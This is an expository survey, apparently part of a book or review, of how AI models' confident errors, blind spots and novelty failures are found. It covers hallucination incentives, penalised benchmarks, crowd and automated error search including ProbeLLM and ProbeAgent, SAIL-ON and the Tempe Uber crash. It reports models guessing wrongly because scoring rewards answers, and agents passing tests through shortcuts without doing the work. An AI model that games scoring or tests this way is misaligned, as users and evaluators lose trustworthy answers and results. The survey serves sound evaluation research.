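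If the reward is part of the cause, changing it should help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested this by giving models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the incentive explanation, since learning when to decline does not require new facts. The size of the credit sets the balance between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

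The right balance also depends on the question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and users rarely say how much harm a mistake would do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that tests without stated penalties are closer to real use in this respect. A model that handles stated penalties perfectly would still have to judge the stakes in most conversations. Web search can supply many missing facts, including recent ones, but accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.

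### Scores in late 2026

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and scores declining to answer as zero. When the test appeared that November, only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of declining, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

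The best models have improved a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but scores only 46 because it got about 22% wrong. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. It scores higher than Fable 5.1 whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

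When Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. It resembles the missed alarm rate of a novelty detector, and a model can lower it by declining more often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its overall score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The published scores do not show how many of the declined questions Argon could have answered, which would be the equivalent of a false alarm rate.

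The test also covers only factual recall. A model that can identify which dates it cannot recall can still fail to detect that the dog's weight is missing, because detecting the omission requires checking whether the question contains enough information.

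## Finding the inputs a model is confidently wrong about

We can count a model's wrong answers on a factual test because somebody has already looked up the right ones. For most of a deployed model's outputs, nobody has. People still discover some mistakes, as when a customer complains about a fraudulent charge that a bank's fraud detector missed. But a page of hate speech that a filter misses usually goes unnoticed, so the filter's owner has to pay people to look for such pages.

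### Why the usual checks miss confident errors

Suppose a filter has passed 10,000 pages as harmless. It was very confident about 9,900 of them, and 10 of those contain hate speech. It was unsure about the other 100, and 40 of those contain hate speech. The owner can check only 100 pages. A random sample of that size would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of the 10 confident errors.

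Checking the 100 pages on which the filter had low confidence finds 40 errors, but none of the errors it made with high confidence. Engineers often use this method, called uncertainty sampling, to choose which inputs to label when improving a model. It works well for that purpose because borderline examples show where the boundary between classes should go. But it selects only inputs on which the model has low confidence, so it misses confident errors.

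### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues asked people to find the mistakes instead. They compared this to companies hiring "white hat" hackers to break into their own systems. Their system, Beat the Machine, recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first version, a worker earned 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the filter misclassified. Trusted reviewers decided what each page really contained.

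This version worked poorly because workers waited anywhere from a few minutes to several hours to find out whether they had succeeded. The researchers then had the filter classify each page immediately. But workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and disputing the filter's correct decisions.

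The final version split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and tied the bonus to the filter's confidence. A page the filter got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one it got wrong with 75% confidence earned proportionally less.

For comparison, student reviewers checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. They found errors in 9% of the pages for a hate speech filter and 16% for an adult content filter, while the rates among the players' submissions were 27% and just over 25%. A quarter of the errors players found were offensive pages that the filter had called harmless with 100% confidence, but most of the errors students found were near misses.

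The errors the players found also followed patterns. A new classifier trained on some of their pages could sort the rest into offensive and harmless fairly accurately, but it did badly on the students' pages. The filters therefore seem to have had whole areas of weakness that the usual sampling missed.

The percentages probably overstate the players' success, because players saw the filter's decision before submitting a page and could drop the pages it got right. The students had to count every page in their sample. It would be fairer to compare the cost of finding each confident error.

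Attenberg and colleagues published a longer account in 2015. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described applying the idea to financial misconduct by having analysts invent cases that a detection system might miss. Later systems gave people more guidance. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) summarised a model's confident predictions as simple rules and asked people to find examples that fit a rule but have a different label. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) built Deblinder, which helps developers organise failure reports from the public, and showed that collecting more data on the groups they identified could improve a model.

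### Guided search through unlabelled data

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of which inputs to check. Their method takes unlabelled inputs and needs only the model's answer and confidence for each one. The user picks a critical class, for which false positives are harmful, and the method searches the inputs that the model confidently assigned to that class. A person then labels the inputs it selects, up to a fixed number.

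The method works only if confident errors cluster, as they do when a training set contains no white dogs, and the available features can describe the clusters. If either condition fails, finding one error doesn't help find the next, and the search does no better than random checking.

The first stage divides the inputs into groups with short descriptions. For text, a description might be "contains *plot* and does not contain *boring*". Each candidate description q has a cost:

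g(q) = λ₁(spread of features within the group) − λ₂(distance of features from other groups) + λ₃(spread of confidence within the group) − λ₄(distance of confidence from other groups) + λ₅(length of the description)

The algorithm repeatedly adds the description that covers the most ungrouped inputs relative to its penalty, until every input belongs to a group. Inputs in a group have similar features and get similar confidence from the model, so the model has probably treated them alike. A person can read the descriptions to see what kinds of input the model gets wrong.

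In the second stage, the algorithm has to divide its budget between groups that have already produced errors and groups it has hardly examined. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm checks one input from each group and then always picks the group with the highest score:

score(i) = ūᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

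Here ūᵢ is the average reward from group i so far, nᵢ is the number of checks in that group and n is the total number of checks. A confirmed error earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty for labelling. Suppose five checks in one group have found three errors and two checks in another have found one. Ignoring the penalty, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, but the scores are 1.48 and 1.90, so the algorithm checks the less explored group next.

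Each check also removes an input from its group, which changes the share of errors among those that remain. The algorithm therefore gives old results less weight as a group shrinks. A result obtained when a group had 100 unchecked inputs counts half as much once 50 are left.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative
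- 10,000 sentences about films, labelled subjective or objective
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with a model trained on electronics and tested on books
- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in the training half

On the photographs, the groups included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The algorithm checked few of the white cats, which the model had been trained on, and kept checking white chihuahuas until none were left. It earned a total reward closer to that of an ideal search than random checking or uncertainty sampling did. It also did better than checking the inputs furthest from the training data, even though that method needed access to that data.

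In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the blind spots by removing groups of training examples, so the errors were likely to cluster. The Amazon reviews were a more natural test, and a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better there at choosing among the groups. The threshold for a "confident" prediction was only 65%. A model with accurate confidence scores would be wrong on 35% of the inputs it scored at 65%, so some of the errors were to be expected.

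### Coverage as an alternative to counting errors

The bandit's reward also encourages it to find the same kind of error repeatedly. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that finding a tenth misclassified white chihuahua earns as much as finding the first error of a new kind. The reward ignores how much of a blind spot the discovered errors reveal, and it gives a rare, isolated error the same value as one that affects many inputs.

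They proposed measuring how well the discovered errors represent the whole collection:

U = Σₓ cₓ · max_{q∈S} sim(x, q)

The sum covers every input x in the search, cₓ is the model's confidence on x, and S is the set of errors found so far. The similarity sim(x, q) is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the inputs get farther apart. Each input counts according to its similarity to the nearest known error.

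For example, suppose a model has labelled ten images "cat" with the same confidence. Six show white dogs and four show brown dogs, but the search has to pay for a label to learn that an image is an error. Two images have a similarity of 0.9 if they come from the same group and 0 otherwise. The search has found one white dog. It now estimates a 90% chance that another white image is an error and a 50% chance for a brown one:

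| | Another white dog | A brown dog |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is an error | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain when counting errors | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gain in coverage if it is an error | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Expected gain in coverage | 0.09 | 1.85 |

A second white dog only raises its own coverage from 0.9 to 1. The first brown dog adds 1 for itself and 0.9 for each of the other three. Counting errors therefore favours the white dog, while coverage favours the brown one. (The table leaves out cₓ, which is the same for every image.)

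Finding the set of inputs with the highest coverage is intractable, but coverage has diminishing returns, so an error adds less when more errors are already known. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the largest immediate gain, is therefore guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best possible result if the locations of all the errors are known. In a real search they are not, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates the chance of an error from the model's confidence and from earlier results in the same cluster.

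On the researchers' own versions of the same four datasets, the coverage algorithm achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit. On average, it reached 60.9% of the coverage of a greedy algorithm that was given all the errors. The bandit also did worse than uncertainty sampling, but it was not designed to maximise coverage. For the photographs, the training data contained no black cats. Most of the first five errors that an ideal version of the bandit found were similar tabby cats near a cage, while the coverage algorithm found a more varied set.

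Coverage is better for someone who wants an overview of a model's weaknesses, but finding a rare error adds little to it, because few inputs resemble that error. Attenberg and colleagues cared most about rare mistakes that could be catastrophic. Weighting each input by the harm an error would cause could correct for this, if somebody could estimate the harm. The formula also counts correctly classified inputs as covered when they resemble an error, so it can exaggerate the size of a blind spot.

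### Blind spots from an incomplete simulator

These searches need features that distinguish the errors from other inputs. An agent trained in a simulator may lack such features. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car cannot tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on when it should pull over, and more practice in the simulator would not correct this.

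Let s be a situation as the agent perceives it, and π(s) the action it has learned to take there. Then s is a blind spot if at least one real situation r looks like s to the agent and makes that action unacceptable:

B(s) = 1 if there is an r that looks like s and A(r, π(s)) = 1

A is 1 if a supervisor judges an action unacceptable and 0 if acceptable. One unacceptable action proves that s is a blind spot, but s could still be one however many acceptable actions are observed. For example, if one in 50 matching streets has an ambulance, there is a 13% chance that 100 random observations will include none.

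Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a supervisor either correct the agent as it acted or demonstrate the task. Demonstrations are harder to interpret, because a driver who changes lanes does not show that staying in lane would have been wrong. The method estimates the labels' reliability, then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled situations. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, a car that has no category for ambulances may still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour.

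They tested the method in a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which an agent steers a bird between pipes. The "real" game had copper pipes that made flying high dangerous, but the agent could not tell copper from steel. It used the trained classifier to decide when to ask the supervisor for help. These are the results with a lenient supervisor, who objected only to serious mistakes:

| | Average reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
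|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, then a review of the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

With the reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than one that never asked for help. An expert flies low well before reaching a dangerous pipe, so the demonstrations contained no examples of flying into danger. The agent's early differences from the expert were harmless and were marked acceptable in the review, so the agent didn't ask for help at that point and ended up flying too high. Corrections worked better because they came from situations the agent got into.

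An observer can also watch an agent act and infer what the agent cannot perceive. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) did this for a simulated agent that could not tell red from green. When 30% of the agent's actions were random, an observer that did not allow for randomness inferred additional blind spots.

### Describing groups of errors

Labels make individual errors easy to find, but it may still be hard to see what the errors have in common. Some models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They often missed patients without drains, who had not been treated and so most needed the diagnosis. If the hospital's records don't mention drains, nobody can sort the errors by that feature.

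*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated this step. It first uses a model such as CLIP to represent inputs and phrases in the same space. It then looks for clusters of inputs that are similar in content, correct label and predicted label, and describes each cluster with the phrases closest to it. In one illustration, a bird detector has learned to associate birds with sky, and Domino identifies empty skies as a group of false positives.

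To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had at least one known group on which the model did badly, because the group was rare, had many wrong labels or broke a correlation in the training data. Even with a correct label for every input, Domino found only 36% of the groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It gave the exact name in 35% of cases.

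In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests with synthetic images and found that success depended on how many blind spots a model had and which features defined them.

A description that fits a group of images well can also mislead. In an experiment with human users, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that a phrase could fit most of the images in a group even though the model did not do badly on all images that fit it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group. For example, "white dogs" fits a group of errors that are mostly white dogs on snow, but the model may have trouble only with the snow. Someone has to test the description on new images, such as white dogs indoors.

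### Language models as testers

Language models can now write such tests. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model write new ones, either on unexplored topics or as small variations on earlier questions. The question-writing model can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. For each earlier question, the system records how often the tested model erred on new questions based on it, and it uses a rule much like the bandit's to choose which question to build on next.

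ProbeLLM was tested on 12 models from 2024 and 2025, with five benchmarks as starting points, and the models got between 31% and 90% of its generated questions wrong. Each question that exposed an error cost less than 10 cents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of those from an earlier automated method. ProbeLLM sorted that model's errors into 19 groups, while errors from existing benchmarks formed only 4.

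The system counts a wrong answer whether or not the model expressed doubt, so not all of these errors are confident. Another language model describes each group of errors, using typical failures and similar questions that the target model answered correctly. This comparison makes the description less likely to attribute the errors to all white dogs when the problem is snow, but it doesn't test the description on new cases.

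*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added that test for AI agents. Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. A language model proposes an explanation, such as that the agent tends to stop after a calculation without delivering the file. The model then builds new tasks that also require a saved file but differ in other ways, such as a database query with a different output format. If there are at least three new tasks and the agent makes the same mistake in at least two-thirds of them, the researchers treat it as a general habit.

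The system tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| Mistake recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Mistake recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, only about one in five met the standard, and about half described a mistake that did not recur in the tests. A language model's explanation of why an agent failed is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it. However, an agent may still be prone to a mistake that does not recur in testing. An agent that makes a mistake in one attempt out of five has a 13% chance of not making it in nine attempts, three on each of three tasks.

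Building valid tests was also difficult. Of 1,451 attempts, 349 failed an automatic check that a reference solution would pass the test and that doing nothing would fail it. A reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 255 attempts, the test enforced a requirement missing from the instructions, which could make a competent agent look faulty.

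The project collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and produced 536 descriptions of failure types. Two people checked a sample of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

### What a search can establish

A single confirmed error proves that a model has a fault. An unsuccessful search proves much less. If a reviewer checks n random inputs and finds no errors, the true error rate p could still be as high as the value that solves:

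(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 checks without an error, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow three million errors in a billion web pages.

Even this limit requires a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. A guided search chooses unusual inputs, so finding no failures gives no such limit. For the same reason, a 90% error rate on ProbeLLM's questions does not estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary use. An owner needs a random sample to estimate how often a model fails, and a guided search to see what its worst failures look like.

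Each method can also find only certain errors. Lakkaraju's algorithm and Domino search an existing collection, so they cannot find a mistake about white dogs if the collection contains no white dogs. People and language models can supply new inputs, but only ones they can think of, and somebody has to recognise the mistake. A volunteer who shows an insect classifier a twig will see at once that "stonefly" is wrong, but will probably believe the classifier if it gives an undescribed mayfly the name of a mayfly on its list.

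Developers can retrain a model on the errors that a search finds. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues did this with questions from ProbeLLM, two models improved on similar questions without getting worse on ordinary benchmarks. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples. But the old search results may not apply to the retrained model. ProbeAgent compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or surrounding software, and just four pairs had any group of errors in common. Some pairs may have shared more errors, because each search could have missed errors that the other found.

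## Agents in worlds whose rules change

Developers retrain a model between versions, but an agent that meets a change mid-task may have to cope with it alone. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal waters that enters an unfamiliar region. Strange kelp can foul its propellers, a strong current can drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent can degrade its batteries.

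### Why the agent has to check its predictions

A planning agent has a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Suppose the vehicle's model predicts that ten seconds of full power will move it 20 metres forward, but a current also carries it 5 metres sideways. Every later step of the plan then starts from the wrong place. A learned policy, which maps each observation directly to an action, fails for a similar reason. It keeps choosing the actions that training rewarded under the old conditions.

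An anomaly detector on the vehicle's camera may miss a current, because water can look the same with or without one. To detect the current, the agent has to compare the outcome of an action with the outcome it predicted. A policy that makes no predictions can only detect a drop in its rewards, which is little help in identifying the cause.

Comparing predictions with outcomes takes longer when the outcomes involve chance. In a deterministic game, a single wrong prediction proves the model is wrong. But suppose a die that used to show a six one time in six now shows it one time in three. An agent comparing these two possibilities would typically need about 36 rolls before the evidence favoured the loaded die by 20 to 1.

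### Langley's problem statement

Langley defined open-world learning by what the agent starts with and what it has to find:

- **Given:** an agent whose expertise is good enough for a range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse
- **Find:** when the changes occurred, and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again

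He assumed that the changes last long enough to be worth learning about. He also ruled out relearning everything from scratch, because most of the old expertise is still correct. Reinforcement learning can need millions of attempts, and a vehicle in a strong current can't make that many.

Researchers usually divide the work into three steps. The agent detects that something has changed, characterises the change, and accommodates it by altering its model or behaviour. If an underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause might be a cross-current or a misaligned propeller. These need different repairs, so the agent has to choose an explanation before it changes its model.

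Langley also suggested that global changes would do more damage than local ones but that agents would recover from them faster. If all the water becomes thicker, the vehicle can learn about the change every time it moves, but it can learn about a single patch of kelp only by running into it.

### From a wrong prediction to a repaired model

CartPole, a standard simulated task, is simple enough to illustrate all three steps. An agent pushes a cart left or right 50 times a second to keep a pole balanced on it. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) used an agent that simulates both pushes before each move and chooses the better one. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but it cannot observe a constant sideways force that a tester can add to the cart.

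Suppose each push has a force of 10 newtons and the tester adds a hidden force of 4 newtons to the right. If the pole is nearly upright and still, the standard equations give these changes in the cart's speed:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Push right | +0.20 m/s | +0.27 m/s |
| Push left | −0.20 m/s | −0.12 m/s |

In CartPole, the agent pushes the cart right and it speeds up more than expected. Because the physics is deterministic, this one error is enough to detect that something has changed. Either the agent's pushes have strengthened from 10 to 14 newtons, or something else is pushing the cart right with 4 newtons. The agent can distinguish the two by pushing left. Stronger pushes would change the cart's velocity by −0.27 m/s, but the observed change is −0.12 m/s, so the cause is a separate force pushing the cart right.

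The agent accommodates the change by setting the sideways force in its simulation to 4, then plans as before. It now pushes left about 70% of the time because that cancels the hidden force on average.

The repair is this quick only because the simulation already had a parameter for sideways force, set to zero. An agent without that parameter would have to invent it, and many other additions would fit the same two observations. Boult and colleagues suggested an agent that re-estimates its parameters, but they tested only agents with fixed parameters, which did worse as the hidden force grew. Reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole also made these agents' predictions wrong, but hardly affected how well they balanced the pole.

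### Novelty in the world, the observations and the agent

A change in the world may thus do no harm, and it may also escape the agent's sensors. The theory by Boult and colleagues keeps these possibilities apart. It compares a new state of the world, w′, with the set E of all states the agent has experienced. The new state is a world novelty if:

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E

D measures how much two states differ in ways that matter to the task, and δ is a threshold. In CartPole, D is the average squared difference between what an agent suited to the old world would expect to happen next and what actually happens in the new world. The test for an observation novelty is the same, except that D compares only the agent's sensor readings. An agent novelty is an input that the agent cannot match to any state it knows, or that it assigns to a special state for new things.

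Several kinds of novelty arise when these three disagree, or when a change has little effect:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | The world is new but the observations are not | A second, invisible cart that never affects the first |
| Faux | The world is not new, but the observations are, or the agent treats them as new | A transmission fault in the picture of a familiar scene |
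| Ignored | The world or the observations are new, but the agent does not register this | A classifier that calls a twig a stonefly |
| Managed | The world is new, but the agent loses almost nothing | A moderate change of gravity in CartPole |

The theory measures harm by regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. If the hidden force in CartPole is greater than 10 newtons, no sequence of pushes can save the pole. Regret is then close to zero, so the theory would class the change as managed even though the pole falls.

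Regret also depends on who is judging. A car that cannot perceive ambulances may drive as well as its sensors allow, while an observer who sees the whole street knows that it should have pulled over. Boult and colleagues call cases where these judgments differ nuisance novelties, and warn that test designers must avoid them or allow for them in scoring.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent has experienced. This definition suits a tester who wants to generate changes automatically. The definition by Boult and colleagues is better for judging one agent, since a change that is new to one agent may be familiar to another.

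### The SAIL-ON programme

The largest test of these ideas was SAIL-ON, a program that the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2019 to 2023. It aimed to develop a science of novelty, build agents that could handle novelty, and test them in several domains. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their systems on novelties they had made up themselves.

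SAIL-ON therefore had ten teams design agents and six others design tests, with a firewall between the two groups (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). The test teams built novelty generators for Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, CartPole and the shooting game ViZDoom, and for image and human activity recognition. The Monopoly simulator, described by Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, could introduce changes that the agents' developers had never seen.

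The programme sorted novelties into eight types and illustrated them with chess. The board might gain extra columns, the opponent might adopt a new opening, or a rook and a bishop might swap starting positions. More complex changes included pushing every piece forward one square every three turns, or returning captured pieces to the game after a delay. By the end, each agent had to face all eight types in three domains and in a military simulation.

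A trial began with ordinary games. At a point hidden from the agent, the tester introduced a novelty, which stayed in place for the remaining games. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent raised an alarm after that point and not before. The testers also ran a strong baseline agent with no means of adapting, and computed two measures of performance:

reaction = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

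improvement = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

For example, suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 20% after it, while the tested agent wins 45% after it. The agent's reaction score is 45/60, or 0.75. Its improvement score is 45/(45 + 20), or 0.69, where 0.5 means no advantage over the baseline. The testers also calculated improvement separately for the first and last tenth of the games after the change, to see whether the agent kept getting better.

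Neither measure isolates adaptation. An agent that wins 80% of its games before the change and 60% after it would have a perfect reaction score of 1, because it started out better than the baseline. If the baseline wins no games after the change, an agent that wins 1% gets a perfect improvement score. The curve of performance over time, which Langley had recommended, is harder to misread.

### What SAIL-ON found

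Holder and colleagues draw lessons from the three main evaluations without giving scores. One lesson was that performing well after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents never adapted but still did well because their methods did not rely on whatever had changed, much as the CartPole agent tolerated a new gravity. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that a Monopoly agent that looked only one step ahead and valued the resulting position cautiously did better than other teams' approaches in an independent evaluation.

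Characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it either. In the CartPole example, the agent had to tell a sideways force from a stronger push, but in the last phase SAIL-ON also asked agents to describe each change in the programme's common vocabulary. An agent can correct its prediction of where a chess piece will land without knowing whether the testers class the cause as an "environment" or an "event". Such a description is probably more useful to a human operator than to the agent.

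Some agents did repair their own models. HYDRA compared the expected and actual results of its plans and searched for changes to its model that would make the two match. Another agent, Coltrane, looked for the smallest changes to its model that could explain a novelty. In a test with new physics in an Angry Birds simulator, humans still adapted better than AI agents.

### Games without instructions

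Language models have since made rapid progress on a related task. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goals. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs for each level compared with people playing for the first time. At launch, humans scored 100% and the best AI models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026).

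A review of 160 attempts by two models from that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, found that they could understand the immediate effect of an action and still have a false model of the game. By December, scores had risen enormously:

| Model | Standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
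| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the July figure from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the rest from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the standard test, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The memory features preserve its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

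Much of the difficulty was in keeping track of evidence. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, software that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without Schema and 95% with it. When a game's score was low, Schema replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

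GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it observed.

These results are strong evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules and plan with them. They are weaker evidence that models can detect a rule change, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that the game is unfamiliar. In SAIL-ON, the game looked familiar and the agent had to discover that the rules had changed. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so an agent never has to decide whether a wrong prediction was just bad luck.

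### Novelties that the tester knows

People designed every novelty in these tests, so none was unknown to everyone. Boult and colleagues make this objection formally, arguing that any procedure for generating novelties starts from defined worlds and a list of possible transformations, which together form a closed world. They offer a theory for judging whether a given state is novel, but they do not try to generate all possible novelties.

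The simulator limits which changes testers can make. A tester can change CartPole's gravity because the program has a number for it, but would have to write new code to flood the room. Testers may narrow the range further by how they select changes. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) counted a change to Monopoly as viable if it significantly altered one baseline agent's results. This criterion can exclude changes that would defeat a different agent but don't affect that one.

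The tests still have value despite this objection. A secret rule change in Monopoly is an unknown unknown to the agent even if the tester knows about it, just as a leaf is to the insect classifier, so an agent that cannot cope with the change has a real weakness.

Success is harder to interpret. SAIL-ON's designers did not know the particular changes, but they knew that changes would come and had helped develop the list of types, so they could prepare for new objects or new goals in general. A high score on hidden games is stronger evidence of how an agent will perform on more games from similar designers than of how it will handle a kind of change that nobody has thought of.

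Real environments produce changes that no tester designed, but Langley preferred simulators for experiments because the real world offers few chances to introduce novelty in a controlled way. Developers of driverless cars instead find novelty on the road. Holder and colleagues point out that these developers collect data from many vehicles and then retrain the software, so most of the adaptation happens later, with people's help.

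## Road vehicles and hazards nobody listed

A car on a public road has no control over what it encounters, and a mistake can kill someone within seconds. The first crash in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian is one of the best documented, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what the car's software recorded.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the impact. But its classification of her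 kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
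| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and had only the current one. It then couldn't tell that the woman was walking across the road, which two positions a second apart would have shown.

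The software also did not account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks. It could have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

Open-set recognition adds a label like "other" to a classifier for inputs it doesn't recognize. Uber's software already had this label, but it ignored an "other" object unless the object was directly in the car's path. Rejecting an unfamiliar input helps only if the rest of the system responds cautiously.

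The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the woman about 22 metres ahead at that point, so the car had to decelerate at about 8 m/s² to stop in time. It could brake at about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake hard. After the pause, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gradually.

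Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations that Volvo simulated. Uber had disabled it, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. The operator in the driver's seat was the last safeguard, but she looked down for five of the last six seconds while her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

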